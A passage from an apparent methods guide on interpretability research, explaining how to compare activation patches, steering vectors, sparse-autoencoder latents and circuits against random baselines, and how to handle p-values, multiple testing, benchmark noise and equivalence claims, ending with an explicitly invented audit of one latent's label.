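Wu and colleagues also argue that the dormant path is a real feature of the network. One can describe the three-neuron network using the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 in place of the first two neurons. These directions contribute *x* and −*x* to the output, and the third neuron contributes another *x*, so the network computes *x* − *x* + *x*. In this description, the patch changes one of two working copies of *x*, the one that the network normally cancels.

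The algebra is right, and Makelov and colleagues give the same description. They doubt that it fits GPT-2, because then nearly every MLP between two communicating parts would contain a pair of signals that exactly cancel. The random MLP strengthens this doubt, because if a block with random weights also contains such a pair, finding one in GPT-2 doesn't show what the model learned in training.

The objections to the experiments vary in strength. Wu and colleagues see a patch that reversed only 4.2% of the model's preferences as a failure to find anything, and they point out that the other measure can be large when little has changed. If the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its preference has halved but its answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so they would not expect any single component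 to reverse many answers. That seems reasonable, and it leaves intact their main comparison between the direction and the whole MLP.

The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which is circular validation. A direction fitted that way may only produce one particular answer. In the conference version, they acknowledge that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

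Whichever side of the dispute is right, a researcher with a working patch should test the direction on inputs that weren't used to find it, patch the whole component for comparison, and run the same search on a random version of the component. She should also find out which parts of the network normally write to the direction. In GPT-2, the heads known to carry the position signal wrote to the residual-stream direction, and the MLP did not. Searching in the residual stream is safer in any case, because all later computation has to read from it.

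### Averages that hide opposite effects

Even a patch or steering vector that uses the right path may work on only some inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum post, describes two cases encountered in practice. Researchers usually report the average effect of an intervention over a dataset. If the score rises by 3 points on 60% of examples and falls by 2 on the other 40%, the average is a rise of 1 point, and the intervention will appear to raise the score in a chart of averages.

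One case was a steering vector for agreement with gun rights. The average rose smoothly as the steering strength increased, but plotting the examples individually showed that they responded very differently from one another, and that a significant fraction moved opposite to the intended direction. The other was a latent that seemed important for the sentences about Mary and John but was active for only one of the two orders in which the names can appear.

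The post recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. A researcher who suspects a cause, such as the order of the names, can also measure how much of the variance it explains. Trying causes until one fits, or deleting examples until the variance looks small, would be a new form of overfitting.

The random baseline's effect should also be measured on each example, not only on average. A random direction that raises the score by 3 points on half of the examples and lowers it by 3 on the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it changes every score. A steering vector with an average effect of 1 point has a higher mean than this baseline but may be no more reliable on any given input.

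### What random directions do to a model's writing

Two experiments from 2026 steered models with random directions and seem at first to disagree.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, represents the speaker it is playing, whether that is its default assistant, an assigned persona such as a talking dog, or a character in a story. They steered the model with one latent at a time on 12 prompts, in both directions, with three samples each, which gave 72 texts per latent in six groups of 12. A language model compared these with unsteered texts and described the most coherent change it could find. A latent passed only if its effect appeared in at least 10 of the 12 texts in at least two groups.

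They then put 50 isotropic random directions per layer through the same test, scaled to the peak activations of real latents. Many passed.

| Layer | Random directions that passed | Of those, no distinct effect | Real latents, no distinct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 of 50 | 69% | 26% |
| 17 | 30 of 50 | 77% | 26% |
| 22 | 20 of 50 | 85% | 21% |

"No distinct effect" means that the change was too weak or too inconsistent across groups to fit any of the study's categories. The judge's verdicts matched a human annotator's 92% of the time on a sample of texts from real latents, which indicates that the changes it reported were real. A strong push in almost any direction changes what the model writes, and someone asked to find the change will usually find one. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a latent has a function, and the kind of effect is more informative.

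Danilov and colleagues rely most on the finding that 15 real latents brought out the assistant's traits in another speaker, while no random direction did. This comparison supports the claim for the early layer but provides little evidence for the later ones. Of the 108 real latents at layer 9, 8 had this effect. At that rate, 36 random directions would produce about 2.7 cases on average, and the probability of seeing none would be about 6%. At layer 17, only 5 of 225 real latents had the effect, and at that rate 30 random directions would show none about half the time.

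Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model decline to answer because a question is ambiguous, asks for information the model cannot have, or is harmful. For each reason, they subtracted the average activation on 64 answerable queries from the average on 64 matched queries on which the model should abstain. For example, they matched a question about a real novel with one about an invented novel. Adding these directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more, and subtracting them made it abstain less. Random directions of the same length caused no clear systematic change at any strength.

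They ran the random directions only once and the real ones three times, so they could have missed a small effect. But the outcomes probably differ mainly because the studies counted different things. Danilov and colleagues accepted any consistent change that the judge could describe, whereas Itai and colleagues counted a single behaviour chosen in advance. Steering in a random direction often changes a text in some way but seldom produces one particular effect, so a researcher who names the expected effect before steering has a much lower baseline to beat.

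A direction can have a larger effect than random directions without being specific to its label. In the abstention study, the direction for one reason also changed how often the model abstained for the other two. The random control supports the claim that these directions affect abstention, but to claim that one of them represents ambiguity in particular, a researcher also has to compare it with the directions for the other reasons.

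### Matching length, layer and selection

Random directions should match the real one in length or in how much they disturb the model's other predictions. They should also act at the same layer, because a vector of a given length has very different effects at different layers. In Qwen3-4B, steering early layers often reduced the text to repetition. In Gemma, Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29 because too few layers remained after it for steering to have much effect.

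Selection effects are easier to overlook. Itai and colleagues plotted effect against intervention strength at the layer with the largest difference between adding and subtracting the direction. That is a sensible way to display an effect, but the layer for a random direction should be chosen by the same rule.

Suppose a direction has no effect, and a researcher measures the abstention rate on 128 queries after adding it and again after subtracting it. If each answer were a coin flip, the difference between the two rates would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The largest of 35 such differences, one per layer, would average about 13 points. Real answers are less random than coin flips, so these figures are upper limits, but a researcher could mistake a 13-point difference for a modest effect.

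The random directions in the persona study matched the real latents in scale and layer, but they were not selected in the same way. The real latents had already passed filters for firing often, firing differently for different speakers, and still firing when the prompt was reworded. At layer 17, these filters and the steering test together cut 31,357 active latents to 225. The random directions went through only the steering test, so the control cannot show whether the latents' effects are more distinct because a sparse autoencoder found them or because the researchers chose the ones tied to a particular speaker. Steering and judging a sample of latents that fail the activation filters in the same way would help separate these explanations.

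### Comparing a latent with other latents

Random latents from the same autoencoder are a stricter baseline than random directions because, like the latent being tested, they respond to real inputs and their directions were learned in the same training run.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* applies this baseline to a small network that forecasts the implied volatility of an American stock-market fund, meaning the size of future price swings inferred from option prices. The researchers knew in advance which quantities should matter. By the usual tests, the autoencoder found five groups of concepts that recurred across training runs, and probes could predict four quantities from its latents on held-out data, explaining 27% to 49% of their variation.

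The researchers then patched single latents and compared each effect with that of randomly chosen latents. Latents for moneyness, which is how far an option's agreed price lies from the current market price, had 4.49 times the effect of this random baseline. The other four groups of latents had effects at or below the baseline, including groups for concepts that the probes could decode well.

The researchers conclude that the concepts an autoencoder encodes and those the model uses are different populations. The evidence for this is good but incomplete, because a model may spread one concept over several latents, in which case patching any one of them does little. Patching latents in pairs can detect some of these cases. One pair, for moneyness and the earlier skew of option prices, had a larger joint effect than most of 300 random pairs, with a p-value of 0.030. But five groups form ten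 pairs, and if the researchers tested them all, at least one would reach a p-value that low by chance about a quarter of the time.

Danilov and colleagues also used random latents, but to correct a measurement. They had 11 latents that seemed to switch the model between its assistant and a persona, and wanted to measure the switch along an axis from the average assistant activation to the average persona activation. Steering with any vector that points partly along this axis will move the model along it. They therefore steered with 40 random latents, fitted a line that predicts the movement from a latent's cosine with the axis, and subtracted the prediction from the measured movement.

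The remaining effects of the 11 latents were between 1.0 and 3.7 times the spread among the random latents, measured at the later layer where the effect was largest. A value of 3.7 is impressive, but about one random latent in six would exceed 1.0 if their values are roughly normal. The study also reports p-values below one in a million, but these measure whether a latent's effect was consistent across 40 prompts, not whether it was unusual among latents.

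### A real effect with the wrong description

A vector can have a strong, stable effect, larger than that of any random direction, and still do something other than what its label describes. One example comes from an experiment with function vectors in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. A function vector is a direction extracted from prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding it to a prompt without demonstrations should make the model perform the task.

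The task was to move a month forward by a fixed number. For example, a shift of three turns February into May. The researchers extracted vectors for all 12 shifts, from zero to eleven, first from demonstrations that used every month and then from demonstrations limited to fewer months. All the vectors passed three standard checks. The model could do the task from the demonstrations, two halves of the prompts gave nearly identical vectors (cosines of at least 0.98), and even in the worst set, adding the vectors raised the model's accuracy from 8% to 26%.

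When the researchers read the answers, they found that vectors from narrow ranges of months mostly made the model name a month next to the one in the question, whatever the intended shift. The table gives the share of answers that were correct minus the share that named a neighbouring month. It leaves out shifts of zero, one and eleven, where the two are hard to tell apart.

| Months in the demonstrations | Correct minus neighbouring |
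|---|---|
| All twelve | +0.35 |
| Nine months | +0.34 |
| January to June | −0.31 |
| July to December | −0.46 |
| January to April | −0.70 |
| September to December | −0.94 |

The tripled accuracy could come from just two more shifts working. Without a vector, the model repeats the month in the question, which is right only for a shift of zero, or 1 shift in 12. If adding a vector also gives the right answer for shifts of one and eleven, where the answer is a neighbouring month, accuracy rises to 3 in 12, or 25%, even if the other nine shifts never work.

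In the first check, the model did better at the task when the demonstrations contained fewer distinct months, and its accuracy on the hardest shift rose from 0.38 to as much as 0.83. The poorest vectors therefore came from prompts on which the model was more accurate than it was with the full set. None of the 672 settings of layer and strength made a neighbour vector mostly perform the intended shift.

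The choice of random baseline mattered here as well. The researchers set thresholds for their tests in two ways, from artificial random data and from the real vectors with their shift labels shuffled. The two thresholds agreed in most tests. But in two tests the threshold from artificial data was about 150 times lower than the one from shuffled labels, and in another it was 100 times higher.

These results come from one model and one family of tasks, and a second extraction method produced no working vectors to compare. But checking for this error takes almost no extra work, because the model's answers already exist. The researcher names the most likely alternative description of what the vector does, picks the cases where the two descriptions predict different answers, and counts how often each is right. Comparing the vector with a random direction could not have revealed the error, because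 that comparison tests only whether the vector has an effect, which was already clear.

### Random circuits

Claims about a circuit need to be checked against a random version of the whole circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi, Nicolas Beltran-Velez and colleagues treat a model as a graph of attention heads and MLPs, and a circuit as a subset of the connections between them. To run a circuit alone, they replace the activations passing through every other connection with activations from an altered input. For example, given "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the model should continue with a number above 73, and the altered input might have 1901 as the first year. The closer the circuit's performance is to the full model's, the more faithful the circuit is.

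Each comparison used 100 random circuits, built by taking random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit had enough connections. The test was whether the published circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits. To pass at the usual 5% significance level, the published circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

Four circuits previously found in GPT-2 Small and in toy models were more faithful than large random circuits. The circuits for the sentences about Mary and John and for comparing years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. For the circuits that repeat earlier text and complete code documentation, the random circuits contained 30% of the connections. These comparisons are demanding because random circuits that large often contain much of the real circuit.

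The removal results were less clear. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, removing the documentation circuit no longer did notably more damage. Removing either of the two GPT-2 circuits did more damage than removing the entire model.

That odd result disappeared when the researchers replaced the removed activations with zeros. Under their first method, removing the whole model reproduces its answer to the altered input, while removing only part of it mixes activations from two runs, which may be more disruptive. Claudia Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

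The published circuits were also larger than necessary. About half of the connections in the year circuit, and a fifth of those in the circuit for Mary and John, could be removed without making the circuit less faithful. These circuits are far from random, but even a circuit that beats every random one may include many connections that do nothing for the task.

The random circuits in these tests are at least as large as the published ones, but only the published circuits come from a search for connections that matter on these tasks. Some advantage over random paths is therefore expected. A control for this selection would run the same circuit-finding method on a model with random weights, or on the same model with shuffled answers, and measure how faithful the resulting circuit is.

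## Deciding whether a difference from the baseline is real

Suppose a latent's label scores 0.81 on held-out text. The researcher puts 99 random directions through the same labelling and scoring, and three of them score 0.81 or higher. If the latent were just another random direction, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would finish in the top four 4% of the time. That 4% is its p-value. In general, with M random directions,

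p = (1 + number of random scores at least as high) / (1 + M).

The added 1s count the latent itself and prevent a p-value of zero, which no finite sample can justify. A latent that beats all 99 random directions gets a p-value of 1/100, or 0.01, the smallest possible with that many draws. A researcher who needs 0.001 has to draw 999 random directions.

Drawing more random directions makes the p-value more precise, but it won't make a mediocre latent significant. If 4% of all random directions would score at least 0.81, the p-value will approach 0.04 as she draws more.

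### Testing a thousand latents

If a researcher compares each of 1,000 latents with 99 random directions, and the latents are no better than random, about 50 will have p-values of 0.05 or less, and about 10 will beat all 99.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005, which no latent can reach with fewer than 19,999 random directions.

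Most researchers can tolerate a few false positives if they know roughly how many to expect. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the accepted latents. To hold this rate at 5% when testing 1,000 latents, a researcher sorts their p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 1,000, and accepts the first k latents.

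The number of random directions still matters. Suppose 80 of the latents beat every random direction she draws, and the other 920 behave like random directions. With 99 random directions, about 89 latents get the minimum p-value of 0.01, nine of them by luck. The procedure accepts latents with a p-value of 0.01 only if there are at least 200 of them, so it accepts none. With 999 random directions, it accepts about 84 latents, about four of them false positives.

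A researcher can use one set of random directions for all the latents in a layer. If she matches firing rates, she can group the latents by how often they fire and draw one set of random directions per group. The 1,000 latents must include every latent she looked at, because choosing the best latents first would bias the result, just as choosing the best labels does.

### One latent or a whole method

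A claim about a method's average score needs a different sample from a claim about one latent.

| Claim | What the researcher has to sample |
|---|---|
| This latent's label beats those of random directions | Random directions, and documents to score the labels on |
| This autoencoder's latents beat random directions on average | Latents and random directions |
| This way of training autoencoders gives better latents | Complete training runs |

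The third claim is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose two autoencoders of different designs have average label scores of 0.84 and 0.82, over 1,000 latents each. If scores vary between latents with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors and looks decisive. But if two runs of the same design also tend to differ by 0.02 or 0.03, the result may only mean that one run went better, and labelling another 10,000 latents from the same two autoencoders would not resolve this.

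With three runs of each design, there are 20 ways to assign the six runs equally to the two designs, so a one-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05, even if every run of one design beats every run of the other. With four runs of each, the minimum is 1/70.

When researchers compare averages rather than single latents, a large enough sample makes any difference statistically significant, however trivial. They therefore have to report the size of the difference with a confidence interval, not only the p-value.

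### How much the procedure changes the score

A label's score depends on the passages drawn, the model that writes the label, the model that grades it, the wording of the prompt and label, and the random seed used to train the autoencoder. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues varied the corpus, the passages, the labelling model and the wording of the label, and compared the effects with those of switching between three autoencoder designs. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a measure called purity, which is high if passages that express the labelled concept activate the latent more strongly than other passages do.

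The table gives the percentage of the variance that each source accounts for. The figures come from the paper's appendix and differ somewhat from those in its main text, where passages account for 59% of the variance for simulation on Pythia.

| Model and measure | Corpus | Passages | Labelling model | Label wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M: simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
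| Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B: simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Each row adds up to about 100%, so the shares leave out the lasting differences between latents. The shares also depend on which alternatives the study included. A narrower range of corpora, for example, would probably have given the corpus a smaller share. Comparing two designs on the same corpus removes much of this variation, so the table is mainly a warning against comparing scores from different papers.

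The passages are harder to control. For one Pythia latent, five draws of passages produced nearly identical labels, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

Averaging over latents did not remove the problem. On Pythia, the average simulation score over about 240 latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Independent noise in each latent's score would have moved that average by only about 0.02, so something must have shifted the scores of many latents together. Perhaps each draw took passages from the same places in every latent's ranking. Whatever the cause, a researcher who scored two identical methods on different draws could have found a large difference between them.

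Van der Ben and colleagues used the same grading model throughout and did not vary the training seed, so their shares cover neither source.

### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

SAEBench is a widely used suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its tests. He first measured how much their scores vary when the autoencoder stays the same, by running each test five times with different random seeds on one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B.

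In his main results, the standard deviation ranged from 0.2% to 23% of the average score. The steadiest tests included a version of probing that uses 113 datasets. The least steady was targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether removing a few latents damages one classifier without damaging related ones. Its standard deviation was 23% of the average when the test removed 50 latents and 39% when it removed 10.

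Chanin converted these standard deviations into the smallest difference that a researcher should trust when she has run the test once on each of two autoencoders. If each score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation √2 × s. If s were known exactly, 95% of the differences between equally good autoencoders would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. But five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin used the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which replaces 1.96 with 2.776. The threshold is then

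2.776 × √2 × s = 3.93s.

For automated interpretability scores, s was 0.004 in a test with 1,000 latents, which puts the threshold at about 0.016. In a test with 200 latents, s was about 0.010 and the threshold about 0.04. Korznikov and colleagues reported scores of 0.87 for restricted autoencoders and 0.90 for fully trained ones. One run of each, scored on 200 latents, could not resolve a gap that small.

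Averaging several runs of each autoencoder lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five, although he states 1.6s and 1.0s in the text.

In the smaller test, the trained autoencoder got an average label score of 0.79, while one with random weights, adjusted to have about as many active latents, got 0.69. That is a clear difference, about ten times the standard deviation of either score. The baseline of 0.69 is well above the 0.5 that guessing would give. When Chanin shuffled the trained autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents, the label score stayed at 0.79, so label scores are no evidence about decoder directions.

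### Signal, checkpoints and training seeds

The 3.93s threshold applies only to repeated tests of a fixed autoencoder. To see whether the tests could distinguish between autoencoders, Chanin trained four that differed widely in design and sparsity, and scored each at many checkpoints during training. He defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the spread between the four autoencoders' average scores divided by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next, after removing the overall trend.

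The ratio was 1.8 for automated interpretability, 5.4 to 6.6 for probing on 113 datasets and 14.2 for reconstruction error. Chanin calls choosing a winner from one checkpoint "roughly a coin flip" when the ratio is 2 or less. That seems too pessimistic for 1.8, because a single checkpoint would put two randomly chosen autoencoders in the right order about 84% of the time if both the real differences and the fluctuations are normally distributed. But the four autoencoders were chosen to be very different, and most papers compare similar ones, which are harder to put in the right order.

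Chanin therefore also trained four close variants of one design, with three training seeds each. Differences between the variants were clearly larger than chance would produce on only 7 of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction or how many latents ever fire. For automated interpretability, the choice of variant accounted for 16% of the variance, the training seed for 11% and fluctuation between checkpoints for 72%. For probing with the single best latent on SAEBench's original datasets, the training seed accounted for 71% and the variant for 5%, so if each variant had been trained only once, differences in this score would mostly have reflected the seed.

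### Two tests that fail in different ways

Chanin recommends against using targeted probe perturbation and a related test, spurious correlation removal.

Targeted probe perturbation has a circular step. The researcher trains a classifier for each of several professions, finds the latents whose removal most damages one of these classifiers, and then scores the autoencoder by how much more their removal damages that classifier than the others. Both steps use the same classifier, so its quirks affect both the selection of latents and the score. Chanin found serious failures in this test but did not check whether the circularity causes them. When the test removed 50 or more latents, all four autoencoders, which differed widely, scored worse as training went on. On artificial activations with known features, the score at the standard setting of ten latents had a correlation of −0.03 with how closely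 the decoder directions matched the true ones.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The researcher removes the latents most associated with gender and checks whether the classifier now does better on balanced data. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which uses the test, defines the score as

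(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before).

If removing the selected latents raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.72, and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.90, the score is (0.72 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.4. In this version, a separate gender classifier selects the latents, so the test does not have the same circularity.

Chanin exposed a problem with the test by scoring a perfect dictionary, whose latents had exactly the directions and activations of 4,096 true features. At the standard setting, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders scored higher. Shi and colleagues point out that this dictionary covers only a quarter of the 16,384 features in the artificial data. That can't fully explain the test's failure, because the test's attributes came from that quarter.

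A more likely explanation is that the test removes too much. Each unwanted attribute was one feature or a combination of two, so with a perfect dictionary the test would need to remove at most two latents. It removes ten, and the extra latents may carry information the classifier needs. This would also explain why the test got worse when it removed more latents. With 500 removed, the score had a correlation of −0.64 with the accuracy of the directions, so better autoencoders tended to score lower.

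### Latents that recur across training runs

Researchers can also check whether a latent reappears when they retrain the autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, June 2026). They counted a latent as recurring in another run if at least one decoder direction in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

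Stable latents reached a perfect detection score about 4.5 times as often as unstable ones. Removing stable latents also damaged reconstruction much more than removing unstable ones, even though four times as many unstable latents were removed to compensate for how rarely they fire. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% of labels for stable ones.

Chance can't explain the matches, because in GPT-2's 768 dimensions the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given latent. The comparison with chance matters more for studies that report average similarity without a threshold. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that when training was short, the similarity between runs could stay within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries even though reconstruction seemed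 to have stopped improving. It also treats pairs of runs as dependent, since all 4,560 pairs come from the same 96 runs.

Recurrence distinguished a trained network from a random one, which label scores might not have done. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although latents could still get high detection scores.

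A latent that recurs in every run can still be an artefact, because the runs differed only in their starting weights and used the same activations in the same order. A latent would be likely to recur if it came from a repeated phrase in the training text, or if the training objective favoured it, like the "formal French" latent in a network that handles language and tone separately. The type of autoencoder also changes the result. On the same layer of GPT-2, an older design with a penalty on large activations had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones at a similar sparsity, but it reconstructed the activations less well. Since GPT-2 itself hadn't changed, the difference in stability came from the autoencoders. Varying the text and the design as well as the seed would give better evidence.

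Instability also doesn't show that a latent is meaningless. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in a shared plane. Latents for these features recurred only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided up the plane differently, while latents for the other 80 recurred almost always. Unstable latents in GPT-2 behaved somewhat similarly, together covering much the same part of the activation space from run to run.

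### Showing that two methods are equal

A comparison that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. The BERT experiment, for example, found almost no difference between neurons and random directions, but it could not rule out a substantial advantage for either.

To support a claim that two methods are equal, a researcher has to state in advance the largest difference she would regard as unimportant, called the equivalence margin. She then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

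Suppose she sets a margin of 0.02 for average label scores.

| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.020 | −0.028 to 0.038 | Inconclusive |
| 0.005 | 0.006 | −0.005 to 0.015 | Equivalent |
| 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.003 to 0.017 | Equivalent, though not identical |
| 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.030 to 0.050 | Different by more than the margin |

The equivalence margin should depend on the purpose of the comparison. In Chanin's smaller test, a trained autoencoder's label score was about 0.10 above the random one's, so with a margin of 0.10, a method no better than the random autoencoder could count as equivalent to the trained one. A margin of 0.02 would let a method lose at most a fifth of that advantage. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the results could always make it wide enough to claim equivalence.

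She also has to check beforehand that she has planned enough training runs to show equivalence. If runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the two methods are truly equal, she needs about six runs of each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.02.

By this standard, the small shares for autoencoder design in van der Ben and colleagues' study do not show that the designs are equally good. On Pythia, two of the designs differed by only 0.01 standard deviations in fuzzing scores, but with the study's samples of 100 to 267 latents, the 90% interval would extend at least 0.14 standard deviations to either side. The same two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation. Van der Ben and colleagues also say that small effects do not prove there is no difference. The study used only one trained autoencoder per design for each model, so even a narrow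 interval would have described those particular autoencoders and not the designs in general.

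## Auditing one claim from start to finish

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "Latent 4,017 detects legal obligations". This example and the audit results below are invented. The authors trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a language model, looked through the labels of 2,000 latents and chose this one as an example. A labelling model had written the label from the 15 passages that activated the latent most strongly, all from contracts, and then judged that all 15 matched it.

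### The exact claim

"Detects" is vague, so the auditor first splits the sentence into three claims she can test. The latent should fire on passages that state a legal duty and on little else. Its label should be more accurate than the label of an arbitrary direction. The model should use the latent when it deals with obligations.

She also settles borderline cases. "The tenant shall pay rent monthly" states an obligation, but "The tenant may keep a cat" and "You must try the soup" do not.

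Before testing anything, she writes down what counts as a pass. The label needs an F1 of at least 0.70 on each kind of text and a p-value of at most 0.05 against 99 matched random directions. Removing the latent has to do more damage than removing control latents, again with a p-value of at most 0.05.

### Unseen contracts and three other corpora

The auditor collects 100 contract passages on which the latent fires and 100 near misses on which it doesn't, mostly permissions and definitions. Each comes from a different document that the labeller never saw. A grading model from another developer accepts 82 of the firing passages and 24 of the near misses as legal obligations, so

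F1 = 2 × 82 / (2 × 82 + 24 + 18) = 0.80.

The 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.85, so the label passes, though less impressively than 15 out of 15 suggested.

She repeats the test on statutes, court judgments and posts from online forums. She also has the latent relabelled on each corpus. The last column gives the scores for the label from the forum posts, "rules about what someone has to do".

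| Corpus | Firing passages accepted | Near misses accepted | F1, "legal obligations" | F1, "rules about what someone has to do" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 82 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Statutes | 78 of 100 | 27 of 100 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Court judgments | 71 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Forum posts | 21 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

The original label holds on statutes and, narrowly, on judgments, where the interval's lower end is about 0.66. It fails on forum posts because the latent also fires on house rules and the rules of card games. The original passages came from contracts, where nearly every rule is a legal one, so they could not show whether the latent responds to legal rules or to rules in general.

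*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a translation model. If every doctor in the data is a man, a neuron that responds to doctors looks the same as one that responds to men. Only a neuron that responds to doctors would suggest that the model infers gender from profession.

The broader label does about as well on legal text and much better on forum posts. But the auditor chose it after seeing the scores, so she would want to confirm it on a fifth corpus.

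### Ninety-nine random directions

She then draws 99 random directions whose covariance matches that of the layer's activations, and sets their thresholds so that they fire as often as the latent. Each direction gets a label based on the 15 contract passages that activate it most strongly, and goes through the same test on unseen contracts. Their F1 scores range from 0.38 to 0.86, with a median of 0.63. Six score 0.80 or more, including one labelled "payment deadlines". The latent's p-value is therefore (1 + 6) / 100 = 0.07, which is above the cutoff.

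The authors' search weakens this result further. If about 6% of random directions do this well, a search through 2,000 of them would turn up about 120.

The latent looks better in one comparison. Its label scores at least 0.72 on all three kinds of legal text, and only one of the 99 random directions has a label that does the same. The p-value would be 0.02 if she had planned this test, but she thought of it after seeing the first result, so she would have to repeat it with new random directions.

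### Removing the latent

To test whether the model uses the latent, the auditor gives the model 200 clauses that state obligations and asks whether the person named is free to do otherwise. The model answers 182 correctly (91%). When she removes the latent's contribution at every token of the clause, the model answers 168 correctly (84%). Seventeen answers change from right to wrong and three from wrong to right.

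As controls, she uses 99 other latents that fire about as often on these clauses. For each one, she removes a vector of the same length along its direction, at the same tokens. Accuracy drops by 1 percentage point on average, and two controls cause a drop of at least 7 points, so the p-value is 0.03 and the latent passes. But the model still gets 84% right without the latent, so it must be able to answer most of these questions by other means. Removing the latent also lowers accuracy by 6 points on questions about house rules and games, which again suggests that it isn't specifically about law.

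Noël (2026) gives reasons for matching both the tokens and the length in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*. Researchers usually measure a latent's effect at the token where it fires most strongly, but that token depends on the autoencoder. Noël matched similar latents across six autoencoders that Google released for one layer of a model. The matched latents fired most strongly on the same token only 30% to 48% of the time, depending on the pair of autoencoders.

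Adjusting for length can even reverse a comparison. Noël compared the rarest latents of a trained autoencoder with similarly rare ones from a random dictionary. The trained latents typically had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of length removed.

### The sentence the evidence supports

| In the paper | Supported by the audit |
|---|---|
| "Latent 4,017 detects legal obligations." | "In four kinds of English text, latent 4,017 tends to fire on rules about what someone has to do, legal or not, and removing it makes the model slightly worse at answering questions about them." |

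The authors should add that about 6% of matched random directions had labels at least as accurate on contracts as the latent's. The latent can't separate legal duties from other rules, and the longer sentence, though less striking, would stop a reader from using it that way.

### A real audit

The explanation held up less well in a real case. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for latents that fire when GPT-2 Small gets the sentences about Mary and John wrong. The model got 79.7% of the 300 sentences right. The latent that best separated failures from successes had a public label about cryptographic keys. It was active in 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes.

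In 45 of the sentences, John gives Mary "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of them. Perhaps the word "keys" activated a concept from cryptography, which then interfered with the model's choice of name.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this by removing the latent. The model's score on the 45 sentences should have risen if the explanation were right, but it fell from three correct answers to two. They also generated the sentences again with other random seeds. Across five sets, the model failed on 75% to 93% of the sentences about keys, but this latent ranked first only in the original set. The word does have an effect, but these results don't support the explanation based on one latent. Several latents together, or an earlier layer, could still be responsible.

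They also compared the latents with the raw activations as predictors of failure. A classifier using the 100 best latents reached an AUROC of 0.927, and one using the 768 raw activations reached 0.929. The latents had no advantage, even though they appear to have been ranked on all 300 sentences before the data was split for this test, which would have favoured them.

### What each pattern of results means

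Most audits will give mixed results. The table lists common patterns, assuming that each test was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

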